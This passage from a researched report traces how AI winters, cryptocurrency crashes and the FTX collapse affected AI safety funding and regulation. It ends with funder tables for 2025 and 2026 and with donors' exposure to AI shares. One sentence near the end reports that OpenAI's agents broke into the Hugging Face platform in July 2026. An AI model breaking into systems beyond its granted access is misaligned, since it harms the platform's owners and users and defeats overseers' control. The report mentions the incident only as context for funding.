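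The later fall in funding is also hard to measure. DARPA's basic research budget for information sciences, which included some AI, fell 37%, from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. But in 1995 the agency was also spending roughly $60 million on applied work in intelligent systems and software.

### Fear of machines without a safety budget

One speaker at the 1984 panel, the *Science* journalist Mitchell Waldrop, raised the dangers of AI. He had found that the public's fears of computers, which concerned privacy, lost jobs and a sense of helplessness, were as strong as its hopes. He asked AI researchers to "get out in front of this Frankenstein issue", as physicists had with arms control. The other panellists and the audience were there to discuss what would happen to AI if it failed, and none of them took up his suggestion.

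A more extreme fear was by then almost 20 years old. In the 1965 essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it would probably arrive in the twentieth century and, on the whole, wanted it to. He mentioned control only as a proviso and set out no research programme to solve the problem. Lighthill consulted Good for the 1973 British survey, so he did hear from someone who had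 thought about control.

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT had different worries. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that computers should not make certain decisions, whether or not they can, because those decisions call for human judgement and compassion. He also objected to research on speech recognition, partly because governments could use it to listen in on conversations. DARPA ended its speech programme at about the same time, but because of performance and priorities. Weizenbaum's concern did not depend on believing the hype. When promoters of expert systems warned in 1983 that Japan would soon build intelligent machines, he pointed out that leading American researchers had said much the same about their own work in 1958.

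Some evidence suggests that disappointment with AI made the public less afraid of it. In the early 1960s, many Americans expected "cybernation", a blend of automation and computer control, to cause mass unemployment. A government bibliography listed over 800 publications from 1956 to 1963 on this and related subjects, and in 1964 President Johnson set up a national commission. Garvey writes that these fears were fading by the late 1960s, as it became clear that AI's pioneers could not keep their promises. This fits the idea that doubts about AI reduce concern about its dangers. But unemployment was also very low in those years, which would have calmed people whatever they thought of AI, and the bibliography ends too early to show the decline.

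No one appears to have funded research on Good's problem, so there was no such budget to cut during the winters. The federal statistics divide AI research into basic and applied. Strategic Computing's four goals were better technology, its transfer to industry, more trained scientists and better research facilities. Governments did study how badly failures of ordinary computers could disrupt society, and in 1981 both the US Office of Technology Assessment and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, examined the question. Yet computer scientists who wanted to study the social effects of their field complained that such work did not count as serious research and held back their careers.

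### Software that nobody could trust

The 1980s also produced a safety campaign based on doubts about what computers could do. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) grew out of discussions in 1981 among researchers at Xerox's lab in Palo Alto, California, who feared that a computer error could start a nuclear war. Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, follow its history to 1992. When DARPA announced its Strategic Computing program, leading CPSR members published a critique. They argued that automated systems are least reliable in situations no programmer has foreseen, and that war is full of such situations. In their view, giving these systems more authority over weapons would make the world more dangerous even if they usually worked.

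Brian Cantwell Smith, a founder of CPSR, explained that better programming would not remove the problem, because a mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification, but the specification depends on somebody's simplified model of the world. In October 1960, for example, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a massive missile attack after its radar picked up the rising moon, which the designers had not allowed for. People judged the alarm implausible and did not retaliate.

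The largest target was the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. *Star Wars*, a chapter on the professional responsibility of computer scientists, cites a 1985 report in *Science* that the system might need 100 million lines of error-free code. An official at the Office of Naval Research said in that report that he did not want a few bad lines to set off a nuclear weapon.

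David Parnas, a software engineer who had long advised the US Navy, joined the programme's panel on computing and resigned in June 1985. He explained why in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, a set of short essays published that year. An engineer can test a bridge at a few loads and infer how it will behave in between, because small changes usually have small effects. The same method fails for software, because one wrong character can have large effects and a large program has too many possible states to test them all. Programmers normally cope by releasing a program, watching it fail and repairing it, but they could not do this with missile defence. Nobody could rehearse a full nuclear attack, the software would have to recognise weapons and decoys its designers had never seen, and the battle would be over before anyone could correct a mistake.

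Parnas also denied that AI would solve the problem. The rules that programmers extracted from human experts tended to be incomplete and inconsistent, and a program built from them by trial and error could pass every test and still fail on the next case. The United States could never trust a shield that relied on such programs enough to give up its own missiles, and the Soviet Union would build more missiles because it could not assume that the shield would fail.

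The rest of the panel disagreed, concluding in December 1985 that the software was feasible if designers chose a decentralised system whose parts could work independently. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, came closer to Parnas's view. It saw a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war. The programme continued, but Parnas and CPSR had helped to make software reliability an issue for legislators.

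In this case scepticism about AI hype was itself the argument for safety, as it is for some present-day sceptics who want AI regulated. The argument worked because the government planned to give computers a dangerous task within a few years, and the danger was that they would do it badly. But someone who thinks ultraintelligent machines are centuries away has little reason to work now on Good's problem of controlling them. The campaign also asked the government not to build something, which is different from asking it to pay for safety research. And it took place during the AI boom, so it cannot show whether such concern survives a winter. CPSR later gave more of its attention to privacy and the internet, but the end of the Cold War explains that at least as well as the decline of AI.

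### Two winters and no safety field

The AI winters are hard to blame for the long delay before anyone funded research on controlling advanced AI, because the problem was also neglected during the booms. When Good published his paper on ultraintelligent machines in 1965, ARPA was funding AI generously and asking for little in return, but nobody took up the problem of control. Funding was plentiful again from 1983 to 1987, and still nobody took it up.

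If an AI safety field had existed then, it would probably have suffered with the rest of AI. Hutchins recalls that for years after the ALPAC report, an interest in machine translation was "something to keep quiet about", and in Drew McDermott's worst-case scenario, researchers renamed their projects to escape the backlash. Safety researchers who relied on the same agencies and shared the same label would have found it hard to avoid such a stigma. The comparison with today is loose, because philanthropists now fund part of AI safety, and some of them do so because they fear AI will succeed. The two winters are also not independent evidence, since both are known mainly from American and British experience and DARPA was the largest American funder in both.

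## What cryptocurrency booms and crashes did to safety money and regulation

Cryptocurrency is a more recent test, and by then the AI safety field had funding to lose. Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, lost more than 80% of its value between December 2017 and December 2018, and more than 75% between November 2021 and November 2022. Several people who got rich in the booms before these crashes gave to AI safety. The crashes made such donors poorer but gave nobody a reason to change their mind about AI, so they come close to showing how a fall in donors' wealth alone affects safety funding. Cryptocurrency also had its own safety problem, the theft of users' money, and regulators had to decide when to act.

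### Gifts from the boom

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, made the largest single gift in May 2021. The creators of Shiba Inu, a joke currency, had sent him half of all its coins without being asked. He gave many of them away during a craze for such currencies. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that works on the dangers of AI and other technologies, received coins reportedly worth $665 million, after spending less than $500,000 in 2020.

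Nobody could have sold the coins for that much. Buterin gave another batch, of 50 trillion coins, to a COVID relief fund in India. The head of the exchange Crypto.com, quoted in Fortune (2021), thought its real value was "likely much lower" because the market was too thin to absorb that many coins. The institute had the same difficulty. Its tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, show losses of about $214 million on assets sold in 2021 and 2022, nearly a third of the contributions it booked in 2021. The last column below is from the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements*.

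| Future of Life Institute, $ million | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 0.5 | 670.5 | 0.02 | 4.9 | 21.1 | 45.2 |
| Losses on assets sold | 0 | 123.6 | 90.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Expenses | 0.5 | 16.1 | 379.0 | 16.3 | 17.4 | 46.2 |

The $379 million for 2022 was probably in large part a transfer to related organisations, since the institute paid only about $2 million in salaries that year. Nearly all of its 2025 income came from one of these organisations, the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes the institute's executive director. On its *Finances* page, the institute describes part of Buterin's gift as an endowment. So a gift from the 2021 boom was still paying for safety work four years later, despite the currency market's crash in between. Whatever Buterin's motives, his gift fits the two-period model, in which someone who holds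 an asset that is likely to fall should give early to an organisation that can sell it.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who holds cryptocurrency, is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. For each year from 2020 to 2024, he pledged to give at least the value of 20,000 ether, Ethereum's currency, at that year's lowest price. The minimum therefore fell when ether's price did, but he could meet it even in a crash, and he was free to give more. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the fund gave $33 million in 2023 and $41 million in 2024.

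Jed McCaleb, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency ventures Ripple and Stellar, endowed the Navigation Fund with about $1 billion. It made $4 million of grants in its first year and over $60 million by 2025. AI safety is one of several causes it funds. Most of that growth in grants came after the 2022 crash. However, these three donors kept enough wealth to give, and people who meant to give but lost their fortunes first are harder to find.

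### The Future Fund's eight months

Sam Bankman-Fried is the exception, because his losses were public. Most of his wealth depended on FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange, whose foundation opened the FTX Future Fund in late February 2022. That May, in *EA and the current funding situation*, William MacAskill (2022) put Bankman-Fried's net worth at $24 billion and expected him to give away essentially all of it. MacAskill is a philosopher who helped found effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its donors supply much of the philanthropic money for AI safety.

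The fund aimed to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By late June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 for AI worth $20 million. It moved unusually fast. It gave more than 100 outside people grant budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and typically approved their choices within 72 hours. An open call drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks, and 69 succeeded.

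*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the fund gave AI safety about $32 million between February and August. That is roughly 70% of what Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest funder, gave it in all of 2023. Within six months, many AI safety groups had therefore come to depend on a second large donor.

Bitcoin had already fallen more than 40% from its peak when the fund opened, and by June it had fallen about 70%. Bankman-Fried had been using FTX customers' deposits to cover losses at his trading firm, but FTX seemed unharmed, and he was even lending to other companies in trouble. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in early November, FTX could not pay them.

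The founder of a small organisation that provided technical help to charities learned on 9 November that the fund had stopped paying grants, and wrote in *How the FTX crash damaged the Altruistic Agency* that all its money for the following year had "evaporated". The fund's staff resigned the next day and warned in an open letter, quoted by Fortune (2022), that the fund would be unable to honour many committed grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Bankman-Fried's fortune had fallen from $26 billion in March to almost nothing (Inside Philanthropy, *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?*, 2022).

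### Grants to return and careers already changed

Some organisations also had to return money. A bankrupt company's estate can reclaim certain payments made before the bankruptcy, so that creditors share the losses. The American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report (ABI, 2023) describes academics at leading universities who never received their grants and others who were trying to repay theirs before a court could order them to.

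FTX's lawyers listed over 1,200 donations and pursued the largest first. By the time of Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report*, they had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court. *habryka's Quick takes* discusses one of these settlements, in which a British charity returned $4.2 million. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, most remaining recipients were safe only after a deadline passed in November 2024, and until then a cautious charity had reason to leave the money unspent.

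The fraud led to the clawbacks and damaged effective altruism's reputation. A fall in AI share prices would not normally lead to clawbacks, because recipients keep an honest donor's past gifts.

The loss of expected income is a better guide to what a market correction might do. During 2022, people left jobs, turned down others or founded organisations because the money seemed secure. Nobody counted them, though someone in the field later guessed that there might have been hundreds. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for help, but it held them to the same rising standard as everyone else. It later spent $753,162 helping individuals with career transitions, a small sum compared with the Future Fund's grants.

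Most people who had joined the field could not leave as quickly as the donor had. They competed for the remaining funding, which made grants harder to get for everyone, including people who had never dealt with FTX.

### Why the bar rose

After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy paused most new funding commitments in AI safety and related fields. It had no money in FTX, but its capital had shrunk over the year as technology shares fell, including shares in Meta, the source of much of its main donors' wealth. It kept its existing commitments and made exceptions for urgent grants.

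To set a new standard, Open Philanthropy's staff ranked nearly all the grants it had made in these fields in the previous 18 months, together with some made by FTX-linked funders. They then worked out how far down the list a sustainable budget would reach. In January 2023 Open Philanthropy reported that about 40% of its own past grants, by value, would clearly pass, and another 30% would pass under certain conditions. Its best single estimate was that 55% would pass. It still expected its total giving in these fields to stay level or rise, because many more good projects now lacked a funder. The main change was that more people were asking for money, though a researcher whose application failed in 2023 might reasonably have thought that funders were losing interest in AI safety.

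Open Philanthropy could have replaced more of the lost grants by spending its capital sooner. It estimated that its capital would last about 20 years even if it roughly doubled its spending. Some readers of its November announcement wanted it to spend faster. One argued that each remaining dollar should achieve more than usual, because the researchers, their ideas and the vetting of their projects were all still available. Another replied that the weakest of FTX's projects did not deserve rescue, and that it would be better to give people three months' funding to help them move on.

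New grantmakers filled only a little of the gap. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* counts $8.5–9.7 million committed by four of them for 2023, some of which may have come from existing donors. The later recovery is hard to separate from the AI boom. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, and the release brought AI safety far more public attention than any grant had. If AI shares had crashed instead of cryptocurrency, the field could not have counted on an AI boom to help it recover.

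### Who had planned for a crash

Several people foresaw the danger, but there is little sign that anyone prepared for it. MacAskill wrote in May 2022 that the movement's funding could fall a great deal over five years, "especially if FTX crashes". But he urged people to prepare mainly for growth, because they could do more good in a future with more money and because building organisations able to spend it would take time. That reasoning compares the value of success in each future but leaves out the harm of hiring for growth if funding then falls.

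*Crypto markets, EA funding and optics*, a post on the movement's online forum, warned more directly that a crash was inevitable and would leave "lots of dead projects". It recommended funding projects that could adjust quickly if the money ran out. One commenter guessed that 40% of the movement's wealth was in cryptocurrency. Since donors were spending only 2–3% of their wealth each year, the commenter expected the remaining donors to keep funding the better projects, but to fund fewer new ones and set a higher bar for funding.

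That forecast was fairly good for the field as a whole but a poor guide for individual grantees. A donor can survive a large loss because it spends slowly, but an organisation with one year's grant from that donor may have no savings. The simplest protection would have been for the fund to move the money for each multi-year grant into a separate charity when it approved the grant. The Future Fund cannot have done this for most of its commitments, since its staff could not honour them. Holding the money in cash would also have protected it from a fall in prices, though not necessarily from FTX's creditors.

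Expecting a cryptocurrency crash did not visibly reduce spending on AI safety. People who expected one mostly argued about how to spend the money while it lasted. They worried about AI risk because of their views about AI, which the price of bitcoin did not affect. Someone who expects AI itself to disappoint is in a different position, because a downturn in AI could both shrink donors' fortunes and make safety work look less urgent.

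### How the industry paid for its own safety

Many cryptocurrency services run on "smart contracts", programs that hold money and release it under set conditions. Anyone can usually read the code, and a thief who finds a mistake can take the money within minutes, often with no way to reverse the transfer. Companies therefore pay outside specialists to audit their code and offer bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. Most companies do not publish what they pay for audits, so nobody can reliably compare total spending across the two cycles.

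Bounties for reporting security flaws in cryptocurrency grew sharply. In 2018, cryptocurrency companies paid less than $1 million through HackerOne, a leading bounty platform. Immunefi, a cryptocurrency bounty platform that started in December 2020, had paid out more than $100 million by mid-2024. In February 2022, a thief stole over $320 million from Wormhole, a service for moving coins between networks. Wormhole then paid $10 million to someone who reported a different flaw later that month.

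Investors put money into audits during the boom too. The audit company CertiK reached a valuation of $2 billion in April 2022, shortly before the worst of the crash. But no review of contract code would have prevented the Ronin network theft of March 2022, in which thieves took about $600 million by obtaining the secret keys that authorised the network's transfers.

Thefts grew along with the sums at stake. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put them at about $1.5 billion in 2018, $3.3 billion in 2021 and $3.7 billion in 2022. They fell to roughly half that in 2023, then rose to $2.2 billion in 2024 as prices recovered. Better security may explain part of the 2023 fall, but the contracts also held less money.

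The workforce reacted more slowly than prices. The investment firm Electric Capital, which counts contributors to open-source cryptocurrency code, found that their number fell only about 4% in the year after the January 2018 peak, while the market lost over 80% of its value. In the next cycle, the number still rose about 5% during 2022, then dropped by around a quarter by October 2023. Most of those who left had been in the field for less than a year. If AI safety followed the same pattern, it would mainly lose its newest recruits in a downturn, and the loss might go unnoticed for a year.

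The comparison with AI is weaker for spending. A cryptocurrency company that neglects its code can lose its own money and customers the next day, so it has a reason to pay for security whatever it expects the market to do. An AI company would bear only part of the damage if its systems harmed the public, and nobody has a record of past losses of control to use in calculating the value of prevention.

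### Regulation in the first cycle

Some AI safety advocates want to have proposals ready for an AI crash because they think a crash would create an opportunity for regulation. In cryptocurrency's first large cycle, US regulators began acting before the crash. During 2017, companies raised billions of dollars through initial coin offerings, selling newly created tokens to the public. In July, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, concluded in a report that tokens sold by a project called The DAO were securities, so the usual rules for selling investments applied. The DAO had lost about $50 million to a hacker the year before. The SEC set up a unit for online misconduct in September and stopped a restaurant-review company's coin offering in December, within days of bitcoin's peak.

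The cases continued through the slump, partly because investigations take time. In November 2018 the SEC imposed its first fines on companies solely for failing to register their coin offerings. The messaging company Telegram, which had raised $1.7 billion in early 2018, agreed in June 2020 to return $1.2 billion and pay an $18.5 million penalty. Attention lasted about three years, but Congress passed no major law on cryptocurrency. The SEC could act without one because it could apply existing investment laws.

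The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), by contrast, was mainly a response to the prospect that a cryptocurrency would succeed. Officials had been studying the subject since 2018, but the main political push came in June 2019, when Facebook announced Libra, a currency for its billions of users. Governments feared that a private company might come to control an important means of payment. When the European Commission proposed MiCA in September 2020, cryptocurrency prices were well below their 2017 peak and no major scandal was in the news.

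The 2022 crash may have helped the EU finish MiCA, its cryptocurrency law. In May 2022 TerraUSD, a token meant to stay at one dollar, collapsed along with its sister currency, wiping out some $40 billion. EU negotiators agreed on MiCA the following month. They had been working on the text for almost two years, so the collapse could at most have hurried or toughened a law that was already coming. The European Parliament approved MiCA in April 2023, and its main rules for exchanges applied from the end of 2024, more than five years after Libra was announced.

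### Regulation after FTX

US politicians responded faster to FTX's failure than they had to the fall in prices. Three congressional committees held hearings within five weeks, and police in the Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried the evening before he was due to testify at one of them. But the scandal hurt a bill that senators had proposed in August 2022 to put much of the market under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a smaller regulator. Bankman-Fried had lobbied for the bill, which made it hard to defend after FTX failed that November, and it did not pass.

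SEC enforcement actions involving cryptocurrency rose from 30 in 2022 to 46 in 2023, then fell to 33 in 2024, according to the consultancy Cornerstone Research. In June 2023 the SEC sued Binance and Coinbase, two of the largest exchanges. Some of the increase would probably have come anyway, because the SEC had nearly doubled its cryptocurrency unit in May 2022. Enforcement then depended on who held office. Cryptocurrency companies spent well over $100 million on the 2024 elections, and the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase in February 2025, soon after a friendlier administration took over.

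The scandal had led to about two years of tougher enforcement, but the first major federal law on cryptocurrency, the GENIUS Act, came during the next boom, in July 2025, days after bitcoin reached a record above $120,000. It set rules for tokens meant to hold a constant value, and much of the industry supported it because it gave those tokens a secure legal position.

Japan is the best evidence that a disaster can produce lasting rules. Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that handled most of the world's bitcoin trading, failed in February 2014 after losing hundreds of thousands of bitcoins. Japan required exchanges to register from April 2017, and tightened its rules after thieves took about $530 million from another exchange, Coincheck, in January 2018. One rule made exchanges keep customers' assets separate from their own. After FTX failed, customers of its Japanese subsidiary could withdraw their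 money from February 2023, long before most other FTX customers received anything.

In these cases, falling prices alone did little to prompt regulation. Regulators responded to the boom in coin offerings, to Facebook's plans and to failures in which identifiable people lost money. The crash mattered mostly because it exposed such failures. FTX might have concealed its missing deposits for longer if prices had kept rising. An AI market correction could expose false financial accounts in the same way, but it would not reveal whether a model was hard to control.

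Cryptocurrency's harms were also mainly financial. Legislators could add up the losses, hear from the victims and borrow rules from banking, such as keeping customers' money separate. Rules to prevent the loss of control over AI have no equally familiar model, and their supporters would have to persuade legislators to act before the worst harm had happened. The closest precedent for acting that early is Libra, where governments stepped in because they thought the technology might work.

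## Philanthropic money for AI safety from 2022 to 2026

Philanthropic giving to AI safety has grown several times over since FTX collapsed in November 2022, even as warnings of an AI bubble became common. This growth in recorded grants suggests that expecting a downturn has not strongly discouraged donors. However, two organisations account for most of the latest increase, and much of the money that the field hopes to receive next is in shares of AI companies.

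### Giving by funder

Manifund, which runs a website where donors fund charitable projects, keeps a list of the main philanthropic funders of AI safety. These are its figures as of 1 November 2026:

| Funder | Given in 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
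| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | 1 | 4 |
| Total | about 570 | about 1,850 |

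The totals count some money twice. For example, Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, which makes its own grants, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund gives partly through Manifund. The totals also leave some money out. The table has no 2025 figure for Astralis, which raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months. It also omits governments, AI companies' own research budgets, and the Future of Life Institute, which made about $7 million of grants in 2025.

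The least certain figure is the $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. This is Manifund's estimate. In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models, but by November it had still not published a list of them. The figure for Longview, which mainly advises large donors, is also uncertain. Manifund had earlier put it at $350 million, and Longview has since taken down the page that gave the $200 million target. Even without these two funders and Astralis, the expected total for 2026 is more than two and a half times the total for 2025.

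Some of this money will be spent over several years. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety during the year. It committed $352 million in August, about as much as in the whole of 2025. But its grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, covers two years, and its $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three. Yearly spending will therefore rise less sharply than the table suggests. Long grants also give recipients some protection if share prices fall, provided that the funder can keep its promises, which FTX's foundation could not.

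For earlier years, the records of individual funders are more reliable than totals. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical research, security and training new people. On a narrower count, it gave about $46 million in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving fell from 2024 to 2025 and did not jump until 2026.

Totals from different sources are inconsistent. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to climate work in 2023 ($9–15 billion) as to AI safety in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety in 2024, about the same as Manifund's total for 2025. Yet Coefficient Giving alone more than doubled its commitments from 2024 to 2025, so the two totals probably cover different kinds of work.

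Grant records also tend to understate funding in the most recent year because funders publish grants late, and this delay can easily be mistaken for a decline. *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a compilation of grants by funders connected with effective altruism, at first appeared to show a steady decline since 2022 across all causes. Its author withdrew some of the conclusions after readers pointed out missing funders. The public database of Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, may have lacked up to half of its 2025 grants on catastrophic risks.

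### Growth during talk of a bubble

The growth is strong evidence that talk of a bubble was not making the field's funding dwindle. It is weaker evidence that the talk had no effect, because nobody knows how much donors would have given without it.

AI capabilities improved quickly in the same years, and Coefficient Giving cites this as a reason to give faster. The head of its work on AI and biosecurity now expects transformative AI sooner because of progress in capabilities, the rise of AI agents that write code, personal experience with the models and "unprecedented revenue growth at frontier AI companies". By the same reasoning, disappointing revenue would lengthen the funder's timelines and make its giving less urgent, although most of the work would be worth doing anyway, according to the post.

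Coefficient Giving accounts for about 46% of the expected increase and the OpenAI Foundation for another 19%, so the totals mainly reflect decisions by a few people at two organisations. Many small donors could have lost interest without changing the totals much. All the giving through Manifund's website came to about 1% of the 2025 figure.

Opposite reactions could also cancel out. In the earlier timing example, a donor who expects a plateau gives less now, while one who expects a crash gives more. And the list dates from 1 November, less than a month after share prices began to fall, so it contains hardly any decisions made in response to the fall.

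Funders that gave less are a more direct test. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, fell from $5–6 million a year to $1.2 million in 2025 and closed in August 2026. Its managers attributed the closure partly to institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy work. A fund that AI companies set up in 2023 with more than $10 million has announced no new grants in 2026 and seems to be winding down. The Navigation Fund planned to give AI safety $20 million a year, but according to Manifund it seems not to have done so. Neither of the last two has given a public reason, so fear of a downturn may have influenced them. But these losses are small compared with the growth of more than $1 billion in a year that people in the field expect.

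### What the donors own

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Facebook's owner, Meta, spends heavily on AI, so an AI market correction would probably reduce the couple's wealth, as the fall in technology shares did in 2022. They were also early investors in Anthropic. In 2025 they moved that stake to an undisclosed non-profit to avoid profiting personally, according to Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). How much the non-profit can fund from the stake still depends on Anthropic's share price.

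In October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced a similar policy for new investments. When it or the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, invests in a for-profit AI or biosecurity company, it will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. It aims to keep its funding of AI policy independent of any financial interest in the companies affected. The policy does little to reduce donor exposure because it does not apply to Meta shares. But if the new investments fail, the malaria charity will bear the loss instead of the safety budget.

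The OpenAI Foundation is almost completely exposed to an AI downturn because its endowment is a stake of about a quarter of OpenAI. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was valued at roughly $850 billion, which made the stake worth about $220 billion. But the Foundation is expected to give only about 0.1% of that amount to AI safety in 2026. If OpenAI lost 80% of its value, the stake would still be worth about $44 billion, so the Foundation's near-term giving depends much more on its board's decisions than on the share price.

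Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. If he still owns his Anthropic shares, his cryptocurrency may not protect him if they lose value, because cryptocurrency often falls along with technology shares. Astralis has tried harder to spread its risk. It has more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, though its donors may still own AI shares.

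Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for research on wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too much on one funder. In AI safety they have only partly learned this, since Coefficient Giving accounts for over half the money expected in 2026. A long list of funders can also look more diverse than it is. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters of the research group FAR.AI. One is Coefficient Giving, and another, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, has received money from Coefficient Giving.

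### Whether the money falls when the need falls

Donors sometimes defend holding AI shares as "mission hedging", which means owning assets that gain value when the problem they want to solve gets worse. If AI advances faster than expected, the danger comes sooner but the donor has more to spend on it. If AI disappoints, the donor is poorer but has more time. *AI stocks could crash* (2024), by Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes this as a partial comfort for safety organisations in a crash. Todd thought donors' capital might halve, because other risky investments would probably fall too.

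TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues the opposite, that a correction would cut the budget for scrutinising AI just when the need for scrutiny was growing, because the next large donors will be people whose wealth is in AI companies. The nonprofit is Redwood Research, which depends on Coefficient Giving and helped to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. *Does EA’s funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* gives a reason to expect such a cut, which is that safety money is probably most needed if advanced AI goes badly, and AI shares might well collapse in that case. The post also considers the objection that shares are more likely to fall because AI turned out to matter less than people expected.

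Both arguments can be right, because the need for safety money depends on why the shares fell. Any crash would leave donors with less money, but a capability plateau would also give them more time, whereas a serious accident would give them more to do. If debt or competition between AI companies caused the crash, the danger might hardly change while donors' wealth halved, and mission hedging would fail. The fall in share prices in late 2026 looks most like this last case, because capabilities were still rising fast.

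Selling AI shares would protect donors from such a fall, but it could be expensive. Some commenters on Todd's post wanted safety donors to sell because owners of AI shares have a financial reason to oppose a pause in development. Todd shared their concern about bias, but pointed out that if AI transforms the economy, a donor who had switched to a fund tracking the whole stock market might give up more than 90% of the possible gains. He also doubted that selling would prevent a funding squeeze, since other investments would probably fall too.

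### Anthropic's shares after an 80% fall

Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard reports that its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. It matches employees' gifts of shares with its own shares.

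If the share price fell by 80%, as bitcoin's price did in 2018, the company would be worth $300 billion, compared with the $380 billion at which investors valued it in February 2026. The founders' pledge would be worth about $22 billion, down from about $38 billion at the February valuation. That would still be about twelve times all the giving in Manifund's forecast for 2026.

However, the founders could spend the $22 billion only once, while the field needs money every year. The next table shows the yearly amounts if they give away everything they have pledged in equal parts over ten years. The percentages going to AI safety are arbitrary because nobody knows the real percentage.

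| Part of the gifts going to AI safety | Yearly sum at the listing price | After a 50% fall | After an 80% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.1bn | $0.6bn | $0.2bn |
| 30% | $3.4bn | $1.7bn | $0.7bn |
| 50% | $5.6bn | $2.8bn | $1.1bn |

If 30% goes to safety, the field would receive $3.4 billion a year, and an 80% fall would reduce that to $0.7 billion. The $2.7 billion lost is more than the field's expected income for 2026, though the remaining $0.7 billion would still be a large addition to that income. Organisations that had not yet expanded would be little affected, but those that had hired staff expecting the full amount would have to shrink, as some did after FTX collapsed.

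Even without a crash, the pledges may also produce much less than these sums. They are not legally binding, and the philanthropy historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Many of the likely recipients work on global health, poverty or animal welfare. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together held about $370 billion for philanthropy. Paying out 10% of that a year would release $37 billion across all causes.

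Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Any who expect a crash and want to donate first mostly have to wait, so how much they can give will depend on the share price that spring.

The field's current donors may be more vulnerable than this future money. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* guessed that Moskovitz was worth over $10 billion and might spend half of that on AI safety. At the 2026 rate of about $1 billion a year, $5 billion would last five years without investment growth, or two and a half years if a crash halved it first. In 2023, Open Philanthropy expected its capital to last about 20 years. The guess about Moskovitz is rough, and his fortune may have grown since, but a funder that spends a fifth of its safety money each year has to react to a crash much sooner than one that spends a few percent.

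### Too few people to give the money away

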